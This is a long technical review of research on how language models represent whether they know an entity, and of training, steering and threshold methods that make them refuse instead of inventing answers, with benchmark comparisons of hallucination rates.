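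The change in activations is more informative. In the base model, the vectors for real entities lay 23.2 units further than those for fake entities towards the cautious end of the detection direction, which favours openings such as "Unfortunately". After tuning, the order had reversed, and the vectors for fake entities lay 49.8 units further towards that end. The tuned model therefore leans towards a cautious opening for fake names. This would be expected if tuning connects unfamiliar names to caution, but the connection might not depend on a recognition signal from the base model.

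Galeone and colleagues suggest that Gemma invents answers about entities it has detected as fake because copying the entity's name outweighs the detection signal. Near the output, the model strongly promotes fragments of the name, such as "Nor" for "Norlandia". The part of the vector at right angles to the detection direction, which this copying dominates, was about 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it hardly changed the next token. But this imbalance was even greater for real entities, about which the model answered correctly, so copying can't by itself explain the invented answers.

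### Rotating the detection direction

They also tried to improve control by turning the detection direction 15° towards refusal:

d_rotated = cos 15° × d_detection + sin 15° × d_refusal-only

Here d_refusal-only is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, rescaled to length one. The new direction gives the detection direction a weight of 0.97 and d_refusal-only a weight of 0.26, so it is still mostly the detection direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.37, up from 0.12 for the detection direction alone.

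| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake entities with obviously invented names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Subtle fakes, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known real facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real entities with invented-sounding names | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

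The intervention helped on these questions, but the rotation may not be the reason. The test compared the rotated direction with no steering and didn't include the original detection direction at the same strength. In the earlier experiment that the researchers used to choose the angle, steering along the original direction produced refusals for 17 of 20 fake entities and the 15° rotation produced 18, a difference too small to show that the rotation matters. The gain on subtle fakes, from 4 to 18, is also based on only 30 questions.

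### Removing many features at once

Vicentino repeated the search for recognition latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and more recent model trained to reason before it answers. Steering with the best latent, whose AUROC was 0.814, had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, 0.3% of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. This had a much larger effect than removing 200 random features. But when another language model checked the replies, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero. The larger effect therefore does not by itself show that the features help the model decide when to refuse.

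These figures imply that replies that were neither right nor wrong, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. Removing the features therefore made the model answer more often but less accurately. Vicentino concludes that the features form a circuit that induces hallucination rather than one that calibrates refusal. Removing them could also have damaged recall more generally, and the model had little accuracy to lose because only 8% of its replies were correct to begin with. Either way, the result shows why researchers need to check whether answers are correct as well as count refusals.

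### Compensation, other tokens and divided signals

Defenders of the published latents can point out that removal may underestimate a feature because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for what is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for factual recall: when researchers removed one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads:

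self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired the other 0.3. Researchers found such repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Repair could explain part of Llama's low removal value. It is a less natural explanation for the weak effect of the Gemma latents, because that edit adds a signal instead of removing one.

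The model can also hold information about familiarity outside the entity token, because later tokens can attend to the name at layers before the edited one and copy the information. Che and Li found that removing their refusal direction everywhere lowered refusals nine times as much as setting it to zero at one layer and token. Editing the latents everywhere might likewise have a larger effect than their test measured.

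When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction throughout Gemma 2 2B, including at the positions that Che and Li did not edit, refusals fell sharply. This result is compatible with Che and Li's if refusal depends on the direction at many positions, or on other features that overlap with it.

A sparse autoencoder may also divide one signal among several latents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses this as an argument for steering, because removing one latent leaves the others intact, while pushing along its direction adds the signal however the autoencoder has divided it. It acknowledges that steering takes the model away from its ordinary states. A divided signal would explain why removing the mean-difference direction had a larger effect in Gemma than removing either latent. It would also mean that it was a mistake to call one latent the model's detector of unknown entities.

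### Which claims survive

Gemma 2 2B and larger models represent whether an entity is familiar, and changing that representation can change their refusals. The audits do not overturn either finding. They also support the limited claim that Gemma 2 2B's refusals depend on information along the mean-difference direction at the entity token. In Llama 3.1 8B, such a direction can trigger refusals, but there is only weak evidence that the model relies on it.

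Little evidence remains that the two published latents control refusal in ordinary use. Transferring their natural values reproduced little of the difference between known and unknown entities, and the stronger evidence comes from edits that go far outside the natural range or affect the whole network. The features that inhibit refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku have not been shown to do so at natural values either, since the researchers also changed them by large multiples of their normal activation.

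A signal that the model uses should predict which entities it refuses, so observing the model without editing it provides some independent evidence. Brzezinka tested this in Gemma 4 12B, which refused questions about 7 of 42 famous athletes. A familiarity probe generally scored those seven lower than the others (AUROC 0.91). Among obscure and invented athletes, however, measures of familiarity hardly predicted which ones the model refused. The correlation among famous athletes could also have another cause, such as how often their names appear in text about sport. Brzezinka therefore interprets the steering results as evidence of what the familiarity direction can do, and says that showing that the model uses it without steering would require further tests.

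Instruction tuning may plausibly have reused a recognition signal from the base model, but this is unproven. Che and Li computed their mean-difference directions in tuned models, so the result of removing the direction in Gemma doesn't show that the signal existed before tuning. A direct test would compute the direction in the base model and swap its natural values in the tuned model, first at the entity token and then at every later token of the prompt. Copying the whole vectors at the same positions would show how much of the difference in refusals could pass through those vectors.

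## Training a model to refuse when it does not know

To train a model to refuse when it doesn't know, developers need a set of questions that this particular model can't answer, so most methods start by questioning the model. Developers don't need to know which internal signals the refusals depend on.

### Making refusal examples from the model's own answers

The procedure starts from questions whose answers the developers already have, such as "Who directed 12 Angry Men?"

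1. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
2. Compare them with the correct answer.
3. If most are right, add the question to the training data with the correct answer. If most are wrong, add it with a reply such as "I don't know".

Sampling several answers is better than sampling one because a model can guess correctly by chance. Suppose it has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. With one sample, the question counts as known 30% of the time. With ten samples, suppose the question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. It then counts as known only 1% of the time and as unknown 65% of the time, and is left out of the data otherwise.

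An early version, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), used a single answer per question and split the training questions by whether the model's answer was correct. It kept the correct answer in every example, then added a question asking whether the model was sure and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried replacing the answer altogether. *R-Tuning* is now often associated with that second version, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it with "I don't know" as the target. The developers of Llama 3 also questioned their model to find out what it knew before they trained it to refuse.

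On three sets of unanswerable questions, some of them about made-up concepts, Zhang and colleagues' models refused 87–99% of the time. Models trained only on correct answers refused 1–35% of the time, even when the prompt allowed refusal. But a model that refused every question would score 100%, so the researchers also measured how well the models ranked their right answers above their wrong ones. On this measure, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 10 to 17 points higher than it did with ordinary training in three of four tests. For the two smaller models, the differences were under 4 points and sometimes negative.

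A variant needs no correct answers to label the questions. It samples ten answers and computes their entropy:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the ten samples that give answer a. If all ten agree, u is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, u is 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest u get "I am unsure". Choosing questions this way did better in 8 of 12 tests than choosing them by comparing answers with the truth. This is surprising because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as certain.

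### Why unfamiliar facts can teach a model to guess

Ordinary instruction data contain many facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Suppose a training example pairs a question about an obscure player's birth date with the correct answer. The model can't recall the date, so it can reduce its loss only by memorising this one fact or by learning to answer questions about unfamiliar players with a plausible date.

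Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that models learn the second lesson. In their account, a model responds to unfamiliar questions with a "blind guess", the single distribution of replies that gives the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples. In supervised training, this distribution matches how often each reply occurs among those examples.

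One experiment trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which were unfamiliar to it. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C, the model's answers to new questions drifted towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. When those correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers drifted towards an even spread.

They then trained three models on quiz questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and as questions became less familiar it increasingly gave that reply instead of a wrong answer. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but these were assigned regardless of familiarity, and the model's later refusals did not depend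 on familiarity either. So the number of refusals in the data matters less than which questions they are paired with. They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining determined whether models guessed.

#### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Training a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions about entities, varying the share of unknown facts while keeping the size of the data fixed. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts over ten different prompts.

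The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. Stopping when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, left most of the unknown facts unlearned, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all of them and did worse on the test. A linear formula described the relationship well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

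If half the examples in a dataset are unknown to the model, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Accuracy drops to 36.4% once it has fitted everything. When a model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly fell to 55.8%.

Filtering out unknown facts prevents most of this, but keeping only the facts a model knows best can lower accuracy. PaLM 2 reached 43.6% accuracy when trained on facts it had got right with some prompts and wrong with others, compared with 40.5% when trained on facts it had always got right. A strict threshold such as seven out of ten therefore gives clean labels but may discard useful examples.

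Gekhman and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, and their models had no training in refusing. Their experiment therefore shows a loss of recall, but it doesn't show that the models became more willing to answer questions about unknown entities.

#### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated why training a model on new facts makes it less accurate on facts it already knew. If training simply teaches the model to guess, any unknown fact should do similar damage. To test this, they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

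Teaching the model a million new facts lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the facts used realistic names, and by at most 4 when they used random labels. The researchers then mixed random pieces into the realistic names and taught the model 10,000 facts with each kind of name. The similarity column gives the average cosine, before training, between the model's vectors for the new names and those for real cities.

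| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each entity has a key vector k and each answer an output vector u. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old entity by

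change = η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, u_new is the output vector of the new answer, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and the effect is larger the more the two keys overlap. The model predicts the order of the rows in the table but not their size. Random labels still have a cosine of 0.45 with real cities, yet they do about a fifth of the damage.

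This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the lost recall. It is weaker evidence against learned guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model already knew. Kang's models learned to guess when asked unfamiliar questions, and a model could learn that without losing its recall of Milan.

There may be a third mechanism. *PRISM* (2026) cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2024) in which training on poorly stored facts weakened the cues from the particular entity, so models gave generic answers even when they had the knowledge.

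Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. One is self-distillation, which keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and adds a penalty when the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

This reduced the accuracy lost on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The other remedy updates only the attention layers and, like the first, does not teach a model to refuse. The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on known facts, but it learned almost none of the new facts (1%, compared with 95% in ordinary training). This fits the standard account, in which MLPs store most facts.

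#### Features that change as unknown facts increase

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) looked for traces of this damage inside models. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven mixtures of facts, from 0% to 100% unknown, and ran existing sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of each trained model. They searched for latents whose average activation steadily rose or fell as the share of unknown facts increased.

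To rule out chance results, the researchers resampled the test questions 1,000 times. A latent had to pass two statistical tests for a trend and rank among the 1,000 most changed latents every time. For Llama and the other models, 160 to 713 latents passed in each direction. The researchers then used each of these latents to steer the model trained only on unknown facts, and they kept the latents that raised its accuracy.

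| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With the best single latent | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Steering with one latent recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the difference. The model trained on known facts also got 72–87% of the recovered answers right, and steering with latents that showed no trend mostly did harm. Some of the lost facts must therefore still be in the model.

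It is less clear that these latents caused the loss. If they did, the best edit should reverse what training changed. But in both Llama and Mistral, the best latent had fallen as unknown facts increased, and pushing it down further raised accuracy. In Llama, the push was about 70% of the typical length of the vector, so this result also comes from far outside the model's ordinary states. Many of the recovered answers were countries or capitals, and one of the best latents in Llama responds to geographic locations, so steering may partly have nudged the model towards the right kind of answer. Dimakopoulos and colleagues say that their results don't establish the mechanism of forgetting. Their models also never learned to refuse, so the results are evidence about recall, and only indirectly about refusal.

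### Removing unknown facts from ordinary training data

Kang's account implies that a developer could undo refusal training by mixing in ordinary examples that contain facts the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this. Its method, Recall Rewrite, takes a set of general instructions and replies and removes whatever the base model can't recall.

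A stronger model first splits each reply into single claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, this process kept about 79% of the factual claims.

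In the key experiment, they trained this model on three datasets that differed only in the share of known facts in the ordinary replies. Each dataset had 1,777 ordinary replies and the same 302 refusals. They then asked each of the three trained models for biographies of 500 people.

| Known facts in ordinary replies | Biographies refused | Correct claims in the rest | Number of correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
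| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The training examples of refusal had almost no effect on biographies unless the other replies contained only what the model knew. The many more examples of answering beyond the model's knowledge seem to have outweighed the 302 refusals. The replies in the three datasets also differed in length, and the experiment covers one model and one dataset, but these limitations probably don't explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13.

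The cost shows up on questions with real answers. Becker and colleagues tested the full method on three balanced sets of answerable and unanswerable questions and reported precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions refused). Because each set has equal numbers of both kinds, one can calculate how many answerable questions the model refused:

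refused answerable questions = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

| Unanswerable questions about | Unanswerable refused: ordinary training | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: ordinary training | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with nouns replaced | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

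Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled in all three sets. "Answerable" here means that an answer exists, and a model with 4 billion parameters surely doesn't know every answer, so not all of these refusals are over-refusals. The figures don't show how many of the questions the model could have answered. A clearer side effect is that the model refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

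### CASAL: training one layer to separate known from unknown

The methods described so far train on text, but Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) train on the model's internal vectors. Their method, Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning (CASAL), builds the effect of steering into the weights, so steering is unnecessary while the model answers. Most of their experiments use the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

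1. They sample ten answers to each question. A question is known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and they drop the rest. On the players, films, cities and songs from Ferrando and colleagues, only 3% of questions fell in between.
2. They record the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token of each question and average it over the known questions (m_known) and the unknown ones (m_unknown).
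3. The difference gives two opposite steering vectors, v_unknown = m_unknown − m_known and v_known = m_known − m_unknown.
4. For each question, they add the matching vector, times α = 4, to the recorded vector a. The result is a target, t = a + αv.
5. They copy part of layer 16 into a small separate network and train it to output the targets, with the loss

loss = average over unknown questions of ‖t − â‖² + average over known questions of ‖t − â‖²

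where â is the network's current output.
6. They put the trained weights back into the model.

As an example with invented numbers, let m_known = (3, 1) and m_unknown = (1, 2), so v_unknown = (−2, 1) and v_known = (2, −1). If a question about Wilson Brown has the vector (1.5, 2), its target is (1.5, 2) + 4 × (−2, 1) = (−6.5, 6). If a question about LeBron James has the vector (3, 1.5), its target is (11, −2.5). The layer can't reduce the loss by shifting every output the same way, because the two groups need opposite shifts. The shift has to depend on something in the layer's input that differs between the groups.

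The loss doesn't directly train the model to refuse. The layers above 16 don't change, so they must already turn a shift towards "unknown" into a refusal. Llama had learned to do this before CASAL, when it declined about half of the unknown questions in one of the datasets. The same procedure might do little in a base model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

#### Results

Yang and colleagues report that hallucination fell by about 30–40%, though individual results vary more widely. The hallucination rate on unknown questions fell from 50.7% to 32.4% on a part of the quiz dataset TriviaQA that they did not train on, and from 74.4% to 23.4% on a comparable part of PopQA, a set of questions about entities. The method also worked in a model that takes images as input and in one that divides its MLPs among many "experts".

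With enough data, three other training methods did nearly as well as CASAL, ending at 33–35% on TriviaQA and 24–25% on PopQA. These were supervised fine-tuning on example replies (SFT), training on pairs of better and worse replies (DPO) and a form of reinforcement learning (GRPO). But with only 640 examples, CASAL matched or beat what they achieved with 12,800. It also took about a thirtieth of the computation per token of LoRA, a common way to make training more efficient by training small added matrices, because CASAL runs one layer at one position. That figure excludes the sampling in the first step, which produces labels that all the methods need. For 640 questions, this means generating 6,400 answers, which may well take more computation than the training itself.

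The next table shows what happened to questions the model knew.

| Method | Refusals: PopQA | Refusals: TriviaQA | Refusals: EntityQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Accuracy: TriviaQA | Accuracy: EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 7.9% | 8.9% | 91.1% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| SFT | 20.3% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 82.9% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 14.4% | 17.7% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 89.8% |
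| GRPO | 17.5% | 17.8% | 16.7% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| CASAL | 19.9% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

CASAL barely changed the results on TriviaQA and EntityQA (the dataset from Ferrando and colleagues), but it lowered accuracy on PopQA from 91.1% to 85.1%. DPO lowered PopQA accuracy by less than a point. CASAL raised the refusal rate on PopQA by only 1.7 points, so additional refusals, at least as the researchers counted them, don't explain most of its drop in accuracy.

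The counting method is a weak point. The researchers searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and separately for the correct answer. Before training, refusals and correct answers on PopQA add up to 109%, so some replies must count as both. On unknown questions, the researchers did not count a reply as a hallucination if it contained any such phrase, whatever came next. When asked for the religion of Father Jean Bernard, the trained model replied in one case that it had no information about him, then offered a French priest called Jean-Bernard Vataud instead. Other replies named a Claraz and a Vonnard, who appear to be invented. Che and Li would count such replies as answers, so the true reduction in hallucination is probably smaller than reported.

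Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, where their method's hallucination rate was 11.7%, compared with 23.1% for SFT, 18.3% for DPO and 12.8% for GRPO. They report a starting rate of 50.7%, but that figure and the accuracy printed next to it are identical to those for TriviaQA and conflict with the 88.6% accuracy in the table above. The comparison between methods is still useful, but the size of the drop from the starting rate is uncertain.

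#### What CASAL implies about the original model

CASAL shows that Llama's vectors contain enough information to separate known from unknown questions and that its upper layers respond to the difference, but not that the original model relied on this difference when it refused.

With α = 4, the targets shift the unknown group by 4v in one direction and the known group by 4v in the other, so the averages of the targets are nine times as far apart as the original averages. Like the published steering of Gemma, this pushes the signal far beyond its natural range. Yang and colleagues also found that hallucinations fell as the two groups of vectors separated during training. But the loss function trains the model to separate them, so the correlation is only weak evidence about the model before training.

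To settle the matter, one would have to run Che and Li's tests on the original Llama, with natural values of the same difference at the same token. On the trained model, the tests might well detect a use of the signal that training introduced.

It is also unclear what the layer learned to detect. CASAL labels questions rather than entities, so in principle it can teach a model to state a famous person's profession but decline to name their father. But familiarity with the name may be the easiest cue for the layer to use. Averages over a whole dataset can't show whether the layer detects a familiar name or a question the model can answer.

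### Whether trained refusal carries over

In their tests with mixed training data, Zhang and colleagues found that the models' expressions of certainty also helped on a dataset they hadn't trained on. The more recent *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests abstention on many kinds of unanswerable question, including those with false premises and those with no known answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *AbstentionBench* found that current models still abstain poorly and that fine-tuning can even weaken this ability.

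Further training does not always have this effect. Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on the 500 biographies. The model refused 9 after supervised training, 200 after preference training, and 229 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Whether training erodes refusal presumably depends on what it rewards. CASAL has not yet been systematically tested on reasoning models.

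Luo and colleagues tried to trace abstention back to individual training examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one example had slightly more weight in training:

influence of example z = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 test questions, and L(z) is the loss on the example. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how that loss changes with the weights. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, converts this gradient into an estimate of how the example changes the weights. The product with ∇f gives the resulting change in f.

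One high-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply that she is fictional. A low-scoring example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", with a long comparison of the two as the reply.

If the scores were right, doubling the weight of examples scored as encouraging abstention, or deleting those scored as discouraging it, should make a model abstain more. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, neither change reliably did so, and sometimes the models abstained less. Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the researchers replaced the replies with abstentions, and less when they replaced them with answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

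The scores therefore identify questions where a new reply makes a difference, although they fail to estimate what they are meant to. Luo and colleagues scored examples one at a time but changed 2.5% of the data at once, so they didn't measure the effect of any single example. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which also rises if the model abstains indiscriminately. Questions such as "When will AI take over the world?" are unanswerable for everyone, so the results may not apply to questions about unfamiliar names.

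### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods by what they require and where they go wrong. The failures listed for *R-Tuning* are inferences from its design.

| Method | Needs | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* | Questions with correct answers | One answer per question, then ordinary fine-tuning | Lucky guesses give wrong labels; keeping the correct answers also trains the model on new facts |
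| Recall Rewrite | A base model and a stronger model to rewrite replies | Ten answers per claim, plus the rewriting | Refuses more answerable questions and some creative tasks; gives fewer facts |
| Self-distillation | A frozen copy of the model | Running the copy throughout training | Protects recall but does not teach refusal |
| CASAL | A model that already refuses sometimes, and access to its weights | Ten answers per question, then training one layer | Can lower accuracy on known questions; some replies decline and then invent |
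| Rewriting influential examples | The full training data and examples of abstention | Computing scores, then training again | Effects differ between models and can fade during training |

Some of these methods could work together. Becker and colleagues found that ordinary replies containing facts the model did not know nearly cancelled the effect of the refusals, so a developer adding refusals to a general training set would do well to check the other replies for such facts. Self-distillation could then limit the damage from any that remain. CASAL looks most useful when data are scarce and the model can already decline questions.

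Every method that labels questions by the model's answers can end up with outdated labels, because training changes what the model can recall. If the model forgets a fact that was labelled as known, it is still trained to answer questions about that fact. It may also learn to withhold a fact it picked up from one set of examples, because another set trains it to refuse questions about that fact. Developers could reduce the problem by testing the model again partway through training and relabelling the questions, but this would require sampling all the answers a second time.

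## Monitoring, steering and the threshold for refusing

Once a model has some signal of what it knows, someone has to set a confidence threshold for answering. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. An invented birth date matters little in a pub quiz but could cause harm in a legal document.

### When an answer is worth the risk

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose putting this cost into the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and explains the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. For a model with confidence c,

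expected score of answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model gives "Sidney Lumet" a 60% chance of being right, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should refuse. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

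Without the penalty, the expected score is c, which is never below zero. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, said one reason it built its own knowledge benchmark was that ordinary grading rewards models, and the labs that train them, for attempting every question.

A model that can search the web has a better alternative than refusing, which raises the threshold. If searching has an expected score of V, including its cost in time and money, the model should answer from memory only when

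c > t + (1 − t) × V

With t = 0.75, an answer that is right 95% of the time after a search is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. If we subtract 0.2 for the search, V is 0.6 and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

The rule assumes that c is calibrated, so that 60% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.6 are right. None of the internal signals described so far is a calibrated probability. A developer can calibrate one by collecting questions with known answers, grouping them by the signal's value and measuring the share of right answers in each group. The calibration holds only for similar questions, and it can't add information that the signal lacks. For example, a familiarity signal at the entity token gives the same c for a question about a film's director as for one about its costume designer.

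### How often current models guess

The best public comparison of current models is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and defines

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

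The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 25, its rate is 10/40 = 25%.

The next table gives the rates of four leading models. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

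| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

When they don't answer correctly, Astra gives a wrong answer more often than not, while Argon nearly always declines or gives a partial answer. The settings differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but effort alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

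A model can get a low rate without knowing much, since one that declines every question scores 0%. On the earlier, 6,000-question version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate also falls when a model declines a question it would have answered correctly, so it doesn't penalize over-refusal.

Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer then loses as many points as a right one gains, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. One can use these scores and the hallucination rates to estimate how many questions each model gets right and wrong, and then calculate its score under other penalties.

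| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score with no penalty | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Opus answers more questions correctly, so it scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty. Carbon scores higher once t exceeds about 0.35. Which model is better for factual questions depends on how much a mistake harms the user.

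The firm's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%, so it also sets a confidence threshold for answering, though a less obvious one. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 36 refusals, then answers one of the questions it had refused. If the answer is right, accuracy rises by one point and the hallucination rate rises from 4/40 to 4/39, for a net gain of about 0.087 index points. If it is wrong, the hallucination rate rises from 10% to 12.5% and the index falls by 0.125 points. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if its confidence exceeds 0.125/(0.125 + 0.087), or about 0.59. The threshold is higher for a model that starts with more wrong answers.

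Developers have made progress on this test. When Artificial Analysis introduced it in 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes that model's improvement mainly to a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% at maximum effort. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI lost ground.

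OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Fortune (2026) checked archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the stated hallucination rate was first 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. OpenAI's figure and the higher figure may both be accurate if they use different questions or denominators. On easy questions, a model might answer 96% correctly, get 2% wrong and decline 2%. Its hallucination rate would then be 2% of all replies, but 50% by the definition used in AA-Omniscience.

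### Three ways to use an internal signal

A developer can use an internal signal in at least three ways to reduce invented answers without retraining the model. All of them require access to the model's vectors, so only the model's developer can use them unless the weights are public.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per question | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or search when a probe fires | Labelled questions to fit the probe and choose its threshold | One dot product, plus any search | Stops some correct answers; misses errors that look familiar |
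| Steer on every question | A direction, a layer and a strength | A vector addition at each steered position | Makes the model refuse questions it can answer; can garble text |
| Steer only when a probe fires | Everything the other two methods need | A dot product, plus steering on some questions | Keeps the probe's misses; some steered questions still get invented answers |

#### Refusing when a probe fires

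How many correct answers a probe stops depends heavily on the mix of questions. Let u be the share of questions the model can't answer, h the share of those on which the probe fires, and f the share of answerable questions on which it fires by mistake. If every alarm leads to a refusal, then

share of refusals that are over-refusals = f(1 − u) ÷ [f(1 − u) + hu]

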